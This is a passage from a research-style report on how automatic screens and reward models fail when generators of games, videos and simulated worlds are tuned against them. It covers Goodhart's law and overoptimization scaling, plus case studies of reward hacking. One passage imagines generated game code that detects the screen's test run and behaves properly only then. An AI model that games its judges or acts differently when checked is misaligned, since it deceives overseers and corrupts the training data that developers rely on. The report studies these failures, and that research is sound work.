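Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the final distribution when *K* is very large, and it also applies to a screen that accepts each world with probability *s*(*x*). If 20% of the levels in each round of the running example come from the original generator, the edge levels settle at about 9% of the output. If only 10% do, the edge levels settle at about half. The loop is stable in both cases, but a stable loop's output can still be mostly defective. Wei and Zhang similarly conclude that real data alone may not offset the effect of malicious choosers.

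### The contamination trap

A loop can also fill up with defective worlds when the classifier has no blind spot. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, adds those its checker accepts to a growing archive, and retrains on the archive. The model is meant for mathematical proofs and candidate molecules, but the same accounting applies to a library of worlds whose developers want new ones.

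The number of new valid items accepted per round is roughly proportional to *r* × *M*, where *r* is the chance that the checker accepts a valid item and *M* is the share of output that is both valid and not yet in the archive. The number of invalid items accepted is proportional to δ × *U*, where δ is the chance that an invalid item passes and *U* is the invalid share of output. As the archive fills, *M* shrinks, but δ and *U* do not necessarily shrink.

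Suppose the screen accepts 80% of sound worlds and 1% of defective ones, and 10% of the generator's output is defective. When half of the output is new and sound, about 0.25% of the worlds added to the archive are defective. When only one output in a thousand is new and sound, 56% of the added worlds are defective. Keeping that share below 10% at that stage would require a screen that accepted fewer than one defective world in a thousand. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. They count repeated copies of the same invalid item, so a developer who removed duplicates could see lower figures.

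What enters the archive affects what the generator makes next. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model of retraining, every item in the archive can receive a bonus in each round, even if the checker never examines it again. These bonuses accumulate, so an item that passed wrongly once can become more and more probable, while a sound world that the generator has not yet found can become so improbable that it may never turn up. This gives fixed verdicts another way to produce drift, since the bonus depends on being in the archive and not on passing again. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that a pull towards a fixed base distribution limits the distortion but doesn't remove the bad items. They also say the model is not meant to represent how neural networks actually train.

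### What the models leave out

Real retraining uses finite batches, and a batch of 100 levels has a 37% chance of containing no edge level. Chance can therefore remove a rare flaw early on or make it more common than the equation predicts.

However, there is evidence that self-training mostly reweights what a generator can already do, as the equation assumes. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared language models trained on their own filtered answers with models trained on a stronger teacher's answers. Of the mathematics problems that the starting model rarely or never solved, the self-trained models newly solved zero to two per run, while the teacher-trained models solved eight to eleven. A retraining loop should therefore mainly amplify defects that the generator already produces occasionally.

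Real loops also tend to be short. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) retrained a model on its own verified output for two rounds in each of four runs. The second round gained about a quarter as much as the first on easier problems and just over half as much on harder ones. This resembles the early rows of the table, though diminishing returns have many possible causes.

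Zhou and colleagues ran four rounds of generation, screening and retraining with a model that predicts both a video of a robot doing a task and the arm movements that go with it. One screen checked that the video showed the task completed, and another inferred the movements from the video and compared them with the predicted ones. In each round, they trained the model on the new samples that passed, all samples that had passed in earlier rounds, and the original robot recordings.

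On seven simulated tasks that were not in its original training, the robot's success rate rose from 26.9% to 68.0%. On three real-world tasks, with ten trials each, it reached 76.7%, against 20.0% for a comparison model without the self-training. Success was measured by running the robot, so a rising pass rate cannot explain the gain. Four rounds is early, however. In the running example, edge levels would have reached only 2.4% by then, and keeping accumulated survivors and the original data in the training set would have slowed their growth further. With a second base model, two of the seven tasks barely improved, perhaps because the generator rarely produced a useful attempt to select.

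The basic theorems also assume one generator and a screen that never changes. But developers retrain screens, and people's tastes shift with what they see, which *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies. Several generators may also train on one another's output, as in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026). This mixing can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of well-meant selection, so a loop that improves a generator in isolation could make it worse when it also trains on other generators' worlds.

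## Is this the same as reward-model overoptimization?

Chatbot developers ran into a similar problem, called overoptimization, several years earlier. They train a network called a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then tune the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so past a certain point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The reward model is called the proxy, and people's own judgement is the gold standard.

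Like a reward model, a screen is a proxy. It stands in for what designers would decide if they inspected each world fully. Tuning a generator against a screen can also make true quality rise and then fall, but the numerical rules for how much tuning against a reward model is safe mostly don't transfer. The evidence in this section comes from text generators, small simulations and mathematical models, none of which produced training worlds.

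### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways things can go wrong when a decision-maker admits everything that scores above a threshold, much as a screen does.

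Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a judge scores game levels, and each score is the level's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. If both follow bell curves, a level that scores two points above average will typically be only one point better than average, and the other point is luck. Developers who keep the highest-scoring of 1,000 levels get one whose quality is lower than its score but still better than that of a typical level.

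Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches worlds unlike those on which the proxy worked. A judge trained on ordinary levels may have learned that levels with more objects are better. The highest-scoring level among a million candidates could be so full of objects that the agent cannot move. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

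In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the correlation breaks when someone intervenes on the proxy. For example, carefully made levels may tend to have long written descriptions, so a screen learns to reward length. If the developers then tell the generator to write longer descriptions, the scores rise but the levels stay the same.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party that responds to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A generator that writes games as code could add a branch that detects the screen's test run and makes the game behave properly only during that run. If training rewards the generator for passing the screen, code like that would become more common.

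The drift in the running example is mostly extremal. Selection first removes the levels that crash. It then moves the output into the region where the screen is misleading, because the screen passes edge levels more often than sound ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

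They measured distance from the starting model as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. Counting the starting model's gold score as zero, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: *R* = *d* (α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* (α − β log *d*)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The α term produces the early gain, and the β term produces the later decline. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. That formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

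For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence as log *N* − (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*. Keeping the best of 10 gives a divergence of 1.4 nats, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to *N* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved the result substantially, but training four times on the same labels brought no improvement. The size of the tuned model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

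Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at each distance but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early. The retraining loop behaves similarly, since a weaker penalty there is equivalent to more rounds. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend heavily on training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so a limit found with one method shouldn't be applied to the other.

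*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found the same pattern with a different gold standard. Best-of-*N* selection by a learned checker raised the gold score until *N* was about 512, but at *N* = 2,048 the score had fallen to 0.10. When selection instead used a check that ran the answers, the gold score rose steadily to 0.83. The learned checker's score rose throughout, so the fall was visible only in the gold score.

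### How much tuning a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from *M* comparisons, and tuning may move the model at most *K* nats from its starting point, the gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

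√ min(log *M*, *K*)

The derivation treats the true rewards of possible outputs as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *n* draws lies about σ√(2 log *n*) above the average. Using *K* nats is roughly like choosing the best of e^*K* outputs, so the gain cannot exceed σ√(2*K*). The labels also limit the gain. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs, and only some fraction *p* of those suit any given request. The labels contain no information about other outputs, so the tuned model can do no better than pick the best of about 2*pM*.

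Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget *K* should grow like log(*pM*). A smaller budget underuses the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best-of-N setting with the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The difference between √(log *M*) and log *M* was clear only with the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The gold scores did not quite follow a bell curve, so the formula doesn't seem to depend closely on that assumption.

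For a screen trained on labelled worlds, the tuning budget grows only logarithmically with the number of labels. Ten times as many labels raise it by log 10, or 2.3 nats, so developers could draw about ten times as many candidates for each world they keep. If they instead retrain each round on the top-scoring half of the batch, which uses 0.69 nats, they could run about three more rounds. The extra quality would be modest, since with *p* equal to 1, going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by about 15%. The absolute budget is harder to give because *p* is usually unknown. For 1,000 labels, log(*pM*) is 6.9 nats if every label is relevant to every request and 2.3 nats if one in a hundred is.

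These budgets assume that the labels reflect the full gold standard, apart from random noise. If the people who labelled the levels never walked to the edge of the map, more labels from them would not help the screen classify edge levels. Many screens, such as a program that tests whether a game launches, use no labels, so there is no *M* to put into the formula.

In the running example, the share of sound levels peaked when the mix of levels had moved only about 0.09 nats, and by 0.23 nats the defective share was back to its original 10%. The curve has the same general shape as the reward-model curves, but a budget of several nats would have let edge levels make up most of the output.

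A screen's precision measured before the generator is tuned against it is unreliable afterwards. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, points out that training against a checker moves the data towards the region where the checker is wrong. A correction made once therefore stops holding after the next round of training.

### Why the size of the largest errors matters

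A proxy can be slightly wrong everywhere, or nearly right most of the time and occasionally very wrong. In the second case the errors have a heavy tail, so the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a score that equals true quality plus an independent error. When quality and error both follow bell curves, the score remains useful until selection becomes extremely strict. When quality has an upper limit and the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, stricter selection first improves quality and then undoes the improvement, because the top scores come mostly from huge errors.

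With errors like these, even a good proxy is suitable only for mild selection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a score that has a 0.9 correlation with true quality should not be used to select less than about the top half. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes four outcomes as selection becomes stricter.

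| Outcome | What happens to the score | What happens to true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart effect | Stays informative | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Stops being informative | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | May stop being informative | Stays below a ceiling short of the maximum |
| Strong | May become misleading | Falls to its minimum |

They prove that if quality and error both follow bell curves, and quality varies more than error, the outcome is benign even when the two are correlated. In one heavy-tailed example, where large errors occur mostly in low-quality outputs, the outcome is strong, and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which outputs have the errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

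A penalty on KL divergence can also fail when the screen's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a video screen gives a score of 100,000 to one kind of corrupted clip, which the generator produces once in a million attempts. If the generator instead produces it once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 100, but the distribution moves by only 0.006 nats. The other 999 clips in each thousand are no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence while its true quality stays where it started. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

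Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both appeared to have light tails. They also searched for text that would get unusually high scores. If a model gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its responses, it would move by about 13 nats and its average score would rise by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out worse cases.

A pass/fail screen avoids this failure because no world can score higher than a pass, and Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents it. But the running example, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, still ends in the strong outcome, with no sound levels left after enough rounds. This happens because the screen's error depends on the kind of level. Kwa and colleagues suspect something similar in the reward models, since light-tailed, independent errors could not have produced the decline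 that Gao and colleagues measured. So for screens, it matters more which worlds the errors favour than how large the errors can get.

### A pass/fail verdict can saturate

A reward model nearly always scores one answer higher than another, so optimization can continue indefinitely. A pass/fail screen gives the same result to every world it accepts, so further selection has no effect once every world passes.

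Best-of-N sampling shows the difference, because a screen with fixed verdicts limits how far it can move the distribution, however large *N* becomes. The limit is the log(1/*Z*) described earlier, where *Z* is the pass rate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that log *N* − (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* is only an upper bound on the KL divergence from the original model, and that it can far exceed the true value when ties are common. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, scored 0 and 1. As *N* grows, the formula increases without limit, but the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

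Neural networks complicate this, because learning to make one kind of output also changes how often they make others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a model trained by reinforcement learning on fixed pass/fail verdicts. Their checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. By exact reweighting, accepted right and wrong answers would keep their relative odds. In a neural network the odds can shift anyway, at a rate equal to

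*p* (1 − *p*) × (leakage + *q* × separation)

*p* is the share of answers that pass, and *q* is the share of passing answers that are wrong. Leakage measures how far learning to give right answers instead of rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over right ones, and it can be positive or negative. Separation measures how differently the network's parameters would have to change to produce more accepted right answers than to produce more accepted wrong ones, and it is never negative. The effect therefore strengthens as *q* rises.

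The factor *p* (1 − *p*) shrinks to zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. At 99.4% it is about forty times smaller than at 50%, so the drift nearly stops, but this may happen too late. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The prompts included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, which gave the model an easy way to cheat. After training, 99.4% of its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

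In their simpler simulations, the outcome depended heavily on how many of the passing answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness and the pass rate rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. If a screen has few false passes at the start, its pass rate may therefore saturate before the drift does much harm.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared a saturating reward with a graded one in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's actions. A program could determine exactly which facts mattered to each decision, so they could compute the true quality of every explanation. The starting model scored 0.731, and training on this exact score raised it to an average of 0.871.

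When the model was rewarded only for naming the right decision, it almost immediately earned the full reward every time. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers scored the same, so there was nothing to reinforce. True quality ended at 0.714, too close to the starting value to show a real change. A second experiment used a graded reward for citing enough facts to justify the decision, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three mattered. The graded reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. Quality fell in all ten replications, but the size of the drop varied and was statistically clear in only seven.

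Saturation would therefore limit the drift if the screen accepted nearly all sound worlds and gave a plain yes or no. The screen in the running example rejects a fifth of the sound levels, so the pass rate can approach its maximum of 98% only when almost no sound levels remain, which is too late for saturation to prevent the damage.

Many screens, including Xing and colleagues' classifiers, also give graded scores. A generator trained on those scores could keep raising them slightly long after every video looked acceptable.

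### A set of worlds is worth more than its average

Gao and colleagues averaged the gold score over separate answers, so a chatbot isn't penalized for giving the same excellent answer every time someone asks the same question. But 10,000 copies of one excellent level would make a nearly useless training set, even though every level was sound. A generator can therefore become worse at its job while the share of sound worlds rises. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, for example, rewarding a classifier's confidence made the mix of image types steadily more uneven.

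For reward models, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the trade-off between distance and quality. For generated worlds, limiting KL from the original generator also protects variety, which their gold score did not measure. A generator that narrows its output to a thousandth of its original range has to move at least 6.9 nats, even if every remaining world is sound. The limit also caps the growth of a rare flaw. A flaw that affects 1% of worlds at the start can reach at most about 8% under a limit of 0.1 nats, but 36% under a limit of 1 nat. So the limit has to be small to help much with blind spots.

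Another difference is that a defective world harms the agent trained in it, not the generator's user. A bad chatbot answer is itself the failure, whereas a defective world causes harm only through what an agent learns in it, and the agent is itself optimizing against that world's scoring rule. If the agent never reaches the edge of the map, the flaw there may do no harm, but if it learns to exploit the flaw, a small share of edge levels could affect its behaviour in others. The share of sound worlds is therefore only a proxy for the gold standard, which is how well the trained agent does on the tasks its developers care about.

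That standard takes much more work to measure. Gao and colleagues could get an answer's gold score by running one model once. To trace the same curve for generated worlds, researchers would have to train a new agent at each level of tuning on the worlds that pass screening, then test it outside the generated worlds.

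## Has this been seen in generators of video, games and simulated worlds?

Researchers have seen parts of this. Several teams have found video and image generators whose bad output scores well with automatic judges. One team saw a game generator improve under a strict screen but not under a loose one, and another tuned a generator against automatic judges and saw no sign that it was exploiting them. Nobody seems to have tested the full sequence, in which a content or safety screen selects a generator and an agent then trains on the worlds that pass.

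Most of these studies show that a judge has a blind spot, but few measure whether tuning made the defective output more common, which is what the drift predicts.

### Robot videos tuned on general-purpose judges

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used reinforcement learning to tune video models that simulate robots. The rewards came from two existing judges made for video in general, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. When the researchers looked through the tuned models' clips, they found four recurring kinds of bad video that the judges scored too generously:

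- Hidden defects, where blur, shadow or an obstruction covers the place where the physics goes wrong.
- Little motion, where the robot barely moves, so little can go wrong.
- Simplified backgrounds, where the model leaves out scenery that it might have drawn badly.
- Broken physics, where the clip superficially matches the instruction but could not happen.

A clip of a robot sorting two cans, with its defects hidden, got 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, and a clip with a simplified workshop behind the robot got 0.80. The other two examples are less striking. The clip with little motion got 2.76 out of 5 for matching its instruction, and the one with broken physics got 3 out of 5 for physics but 1 for matching its instruction.

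Li and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred before and after tuning, and the average reward stayed within a narrow range throughout. The clips are good evidence of blind spots but weak evidence that tuning made the problem worse. Tuning could still have done so despite the flat average, because the training method compares several clips made for the same request and rescales the differences between their scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this rescaling can magnify negligible differences, so the generator learns from them as if they mattered. The survey also lists blurry frames and motionless clips among the known results of tuning visual generators too hard, which fits two of the four patterns.

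Li and colleagues then tested judges on 80 clips chosen to include such failures. According to the reference labels, 60 showed a failed task or hid the essential action, and 20 showed real progress. Both general judges gave a positive reward to all 60 bad clips. This is partly a result of how the judges score clips, since UnifiedReward-Flex's scale starts at 1 and every clip therefore gets a positive reward. Training depends on whether a bad clip outscores a good one, which this count doesn't measure.

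The researchers' own judge is more informative because they tested it with and without one component. A language model inspects the clip and rates task completion (*T*), physical plausibility (*P*) and visual quality (*V*). A fixed formula turns the ratings into a reward:

(0.7*T* + 0.2*P* + 0.1*V*) × (0.5 + 0.5*P*)

With this formula alone, a flawless-looking clip of a failed task gets a reward of 0.30, while a clip that shows real partial progress but has major physical and visual defects gets 0.25. A generator could therefore increase its reward by making good-looking clips of failed tasks. The added component, a failure gate, sets the reward to zero whenever the evidence establishes that the task failed or the clip doesn't show the essential action. With everything else unchanged, the gate cut the number of bad clips that got a positive reward from 48 to 0. The number of good clips that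 got zero also fell, from 3 to 0.

These numbers probably overstate how good the new judge is. An automatic system produced the reference labels, with no human check, and the team had revised the judge through 16 versions using the same clips. In a broader test, Doubao 2.1 Pro graded whether each score was reasonable, but it was also the model inside the judge. It approved 98.9% of the scores from the version built on Doubao and 88.3% from a version built on another model. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Video models tuned on the new judge gained 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100 on a robotics question-answering benchmark, but the team did no matched training run with a different judge and did not train a robot on the videos.

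### Objects that appear when the judge needs them

*World Model Self-Distillation* describes a video model that sometimes made things appear or vanish to satisfy an instruction. The model receives a starting image and an instruction, and a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) judges whether the resulting clip completes the task. The more confidently the judge answers yes, the higher the reward. The failure occurred when this was the only reward. When instructed to position the video-game character Lara Croft in front of the central arch, the tuned model generated both an arch and a Lara Croft. When instructed to aim a weapon at a doorway, it generated a doorway. An agent trained in such a world could learn that its destination will appear wherever it is looking.

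The researchers added a second reward that penalises physically impossible changes. They illustrate its effect with two pairs of clips but don't say how often objects appeared with and without it. The full method raised the score for realistic physics from 0.694 to 0.882 on a benchmark of 200 tasks, but a vision-language model graded the benchmark too, using criteria close to the training rewards. They also found that generating lower-quality clips to save compute during training increased the risk that the generator would exploit the judge, because the judge needs clear visual evidence to score reliably.

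Mazes make this kind of error easier to confirm because a program can check the route. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a video model learned to draw solutions to mazes, with a vision-language model as the judge. It learned to show a figure moving smoothly along the wrong path, and the judge gave these clips high scores. Rewards calculated from the route itself worked better, but when every solved maze earned the same reward, the model took needlessly long routes to the goal.

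*CoRe* (2026) gives the clearest account of the drift over time. Within a few hundred updates of training against a fixed reward model, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters was producing videos outside the range where the reward model was reliable. Its output converged on clips that all scored highly, but the scores no longer reflected quality. This is extremal Goodhart, the same mechanism as in the running example. *CoRe* proposes continually retraining the reward model alongside the generator.

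### Image generators: did the flaws spread or just survive?

A blind spot spreads only if the defective outputs it misses score better than sound ones. Data from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, allow a rough check of this. They tuned an image generator with four different rewards. One predicts which images people will prefer, one uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present, one uses a language model to check that the image matches the prompt, and the last combines the first two.

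Training on each reward tended to raise its score and closely related ones while other measures of quality got worse. The preference reward led to garish, oversaturated colours, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. The object detector led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. All four rewards led to images with broken structure, such as distorted tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

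The researchers then assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had marked as having such flaws and one without them, and tested which image each judge scored higher.

| Judge | Sound image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference model (HPS) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Object detector (GDino) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching model (ORM) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
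| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

The first three, which supplied the training rewards, mostly didn't penalize the flaws. The preference model did about as well as chance, and the other two gave both images the same score about 70% of the time. Training on a reward that doesn't penalize a flaw should leave the flaw roughly as common as before. This matches the training runs, in which an artifact detector found no meaningful improvement under any of the four rewards. The last two judges preferred the flawed image about 60% of the time, so a generator tuned on them should produce more flaws, but Hong and colleagues didn't use them for training.

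The generator's starting quality also mattered. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, the preference reward raised a 1-billion-parameter generator's realism score from 0.355 to 0.452 but lowered a 7-billion-parameter version's from 0.547 to 0.475. The smaller generator probably had more obvious faults for the reward to remove. Adding a detector for structural flaws, built from about 200 labelled images, raised the larger generator's score to 0.661. The detector chose the structurally sound image in 161 of the 202 pairs, so it also misses many flaws.

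### A game generator retrained on what launches

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the retraining loop. Their generator, a 14-billion-parameter language model, reads a one-paragraph brief and writes a complete project for Godot, a free game engine. They first trained it on 111 reference games from ten families, such as platformers and strategy games. In each round, the model wrote eight candidates for each of the 111 briefs, a screen selected up to two per brief, and the researchers retrained the model on the selected games and the reference games. They tested it on 25 briefs from four families it had not trained on.

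They compared two screens, both of which simply run the game engine. The loose one opens the project and quits, accepting it even if the engine cannot read the game's scripts. It accepted 887 of the first 888 candidates, so it did almost no selecting. Only 73 of those candidates passed the strict screen, which also requires that the engine report no errors in reading scripts or loading files. After the generator trained on the games that passed the loose screen, 8.6% of its games for the test briefs launched cleanly, about the same as the 8.8% before.

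With the strict screen, the rate rose to 42.2% after three rounds and improved on all 25 briefs. Three repeat runs ended at 43.7% on average. The gain came from the selected games. Adding just eight of them to the training set raised the rate to 11.3%, whereas adding 67 duplicates of reference games lowered it to 5.6%.

Launching cleanly was both the training filter and the main measure of success, so more games could have launched without more of them implementing their briefs. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a separate judge compare each game's code with its brief, and they report how many games per 100 both launched and implemented the brief. Dividing this by the number per 100 that launched gives the share of launched games that implemented the brief, which measures how well the launch test picked out such games.

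| Generator | Launch cleanly, per 100 | Launch and implement the brief, per 100 | Share of launching games that implement the brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the loop | 8.8 | 5.0 | 57% |
| Round 1 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 54% |
| Round 2 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 40% |
| Round 3 | 42.2 | 14.4 | 34% |

The loop nearly tripled the output of good games, but it also increased the number that launched without implementing the brief from about 4 per 100 to 28. By this standard, the screen's precision fell from 57% to 34%, even as the launch rate rose steadily.

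The drift would look like this, but there are other possible explanations. The first generator rarely produced a working game for a hard brief, while the later ones often did, and games for hard briefs probably leave something out more often. Retrying until something passes also causes a similar shift, even if the generator has learned nothing from the screen's mistakes. The judge was fairly strict, rejecting 6 of the 25 reference games, though it correctly rejected an empty demonstration project for all 25 briefs. The calculation assumes that both counts cover the same candidates. There were few rounds, and nobody trained an agent on the games.

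The researchers chose a launch test partly because the benchmark's official judge, a GPT-5.5 model that scores the game from watching it, proved easy to influence. In games that used plain coloured rectangles as placeholder art, they replaced the rectangles with free images and left the code unchanged. The art score rose to 1.8 times its former value. Randomly chosen images raised it as much as images picked to suit the game, so although real images arguably do look better than rectangles, the score didn't reflect whether the art made sense. The judge's scores for a given frame barely varied, which rules out noise as the cause. Nobody tuned a generator on this judge, so the test shows only that the judge has a weakness a generator could exploit.

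### What false passes and false rejections cost

To measure how much a screen's errors matter, Zhou and colleagues used simple programming problems, where hidden tests show whether a program is correct. They retrained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 1,300 of its own programs, varying only the share that were correct. Before retraining, the model solved about a fifth of the test problems.

| Correct programs in the training set | Gain in problems solved (percentage points) | Gain if proportional to the correct share |
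| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of programs that were correct. The wrong programs contributed roughly nothing, and did harm mainly by taking the place of correct ones. This is milder than the running example suggests, probably because the mistakes were varied rather than all of one kind. The experiment also covered only one round of retraining, so no pattern could grow over successive rounds.

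They also compared the two kinds of error with training sets of the same size. Filling a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered performance by 1.58 percentage points. Discarding three-quarters of the correct programs available for each problem, then filling the set from the rest, lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that a screen can reject a lot of good output with little harm, as long as enough remains to fill the training set.

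This seems to contradict the running example, in which false rejections speed up the drift. But the experiment fixed the number of wrong programs in each training set, so false rejections couldn't raise their share as they would in practice. Suppose a screen accepts 80 sound worlds and 5 defective ones, for a precision of 94%. If a stricter version rejects three-quarters of those sound worlds but still accepts the same 5 defective ones, precision falls to 80%. By the proportional rule above, about 15% of the training gain would disappear. The experiment also discarded programs evenly across problems, so no kind of problem dropped out, whereas a real screen may reject mostly unusual worlds.

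Generating more candidates helped only when the screen was good. Raising the number per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 percentage points when the screen required a program to pass every test. It added 0.31 points, which could be chance, when the screen admitted only programs that passed at least half the tests but not all of them. The second screen is artificial because it excludes every correct program, so the comparison probably understates how much a moderately loose screen gains from extra candidates.

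### A generator that showed no sign of gaming its judges

In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that draw short physics animations, such as a ball rolling off a ramp and bouncing. Each scenario came with a list of yes-or-no questions about what the video should show. The model earned a reward only if its program ran and the answer to every question was yes.

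Three vision-language models answered the questions during training, and their majority vote determined the reward. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, graded the final tests and was not used for rewards. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's animations that passed this test judge rose from 4.4% to 11.1%. Human graders agreed with the test judge 88.2% of the time before the reinforcement learning and 88.7% after it. For a 32-billion-parameter model, agreement after training was 86.9%. Two people grading animations from another model agreed with each other 87% of the time, so the test judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the models had learned to game the judges.

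However, agreement is a weak test when most outputs fail. People could have rejected every one of the smaller model's passing animations and still agreed with the judge on up to 88.9% of that model's outputs, by agreeing on all the failures. That almost certainly didn't happen, but the published agreement rate can't rule it out. The share of passing animations that people rejected, before and after training, would be much more informative. The test judge also comes from the same family of models as one of the training judges, so they may share some blind spots.

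Even so, the result is probably real, because the smaller model could earn rewards more easily by fixing broken programs than by fooling the judges. Only 30.0% of its programs produced a playable video before reinforcement learning, compared with 81.5% afterwards. The share of playable videos that passed stayed about the same, at 14.7% before and 13.6% after. Most of the improvement therefore came from these repairs, which a judge can hardly mistake. In a separate analysis, the researchers found that accuracy also improved when they controlled for these earlier steps. Longer training might have used up the easy repairs and left the judges' mistakes as the main source of further reward.

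The researchers also tried a judge that read the program without running it. The scores it gave rose at least as high during training, but the resulting animations were worse. The researchers attribute this to code that looked right but drew something impossible or failed to run.

### How much of the chain has anyone tested?

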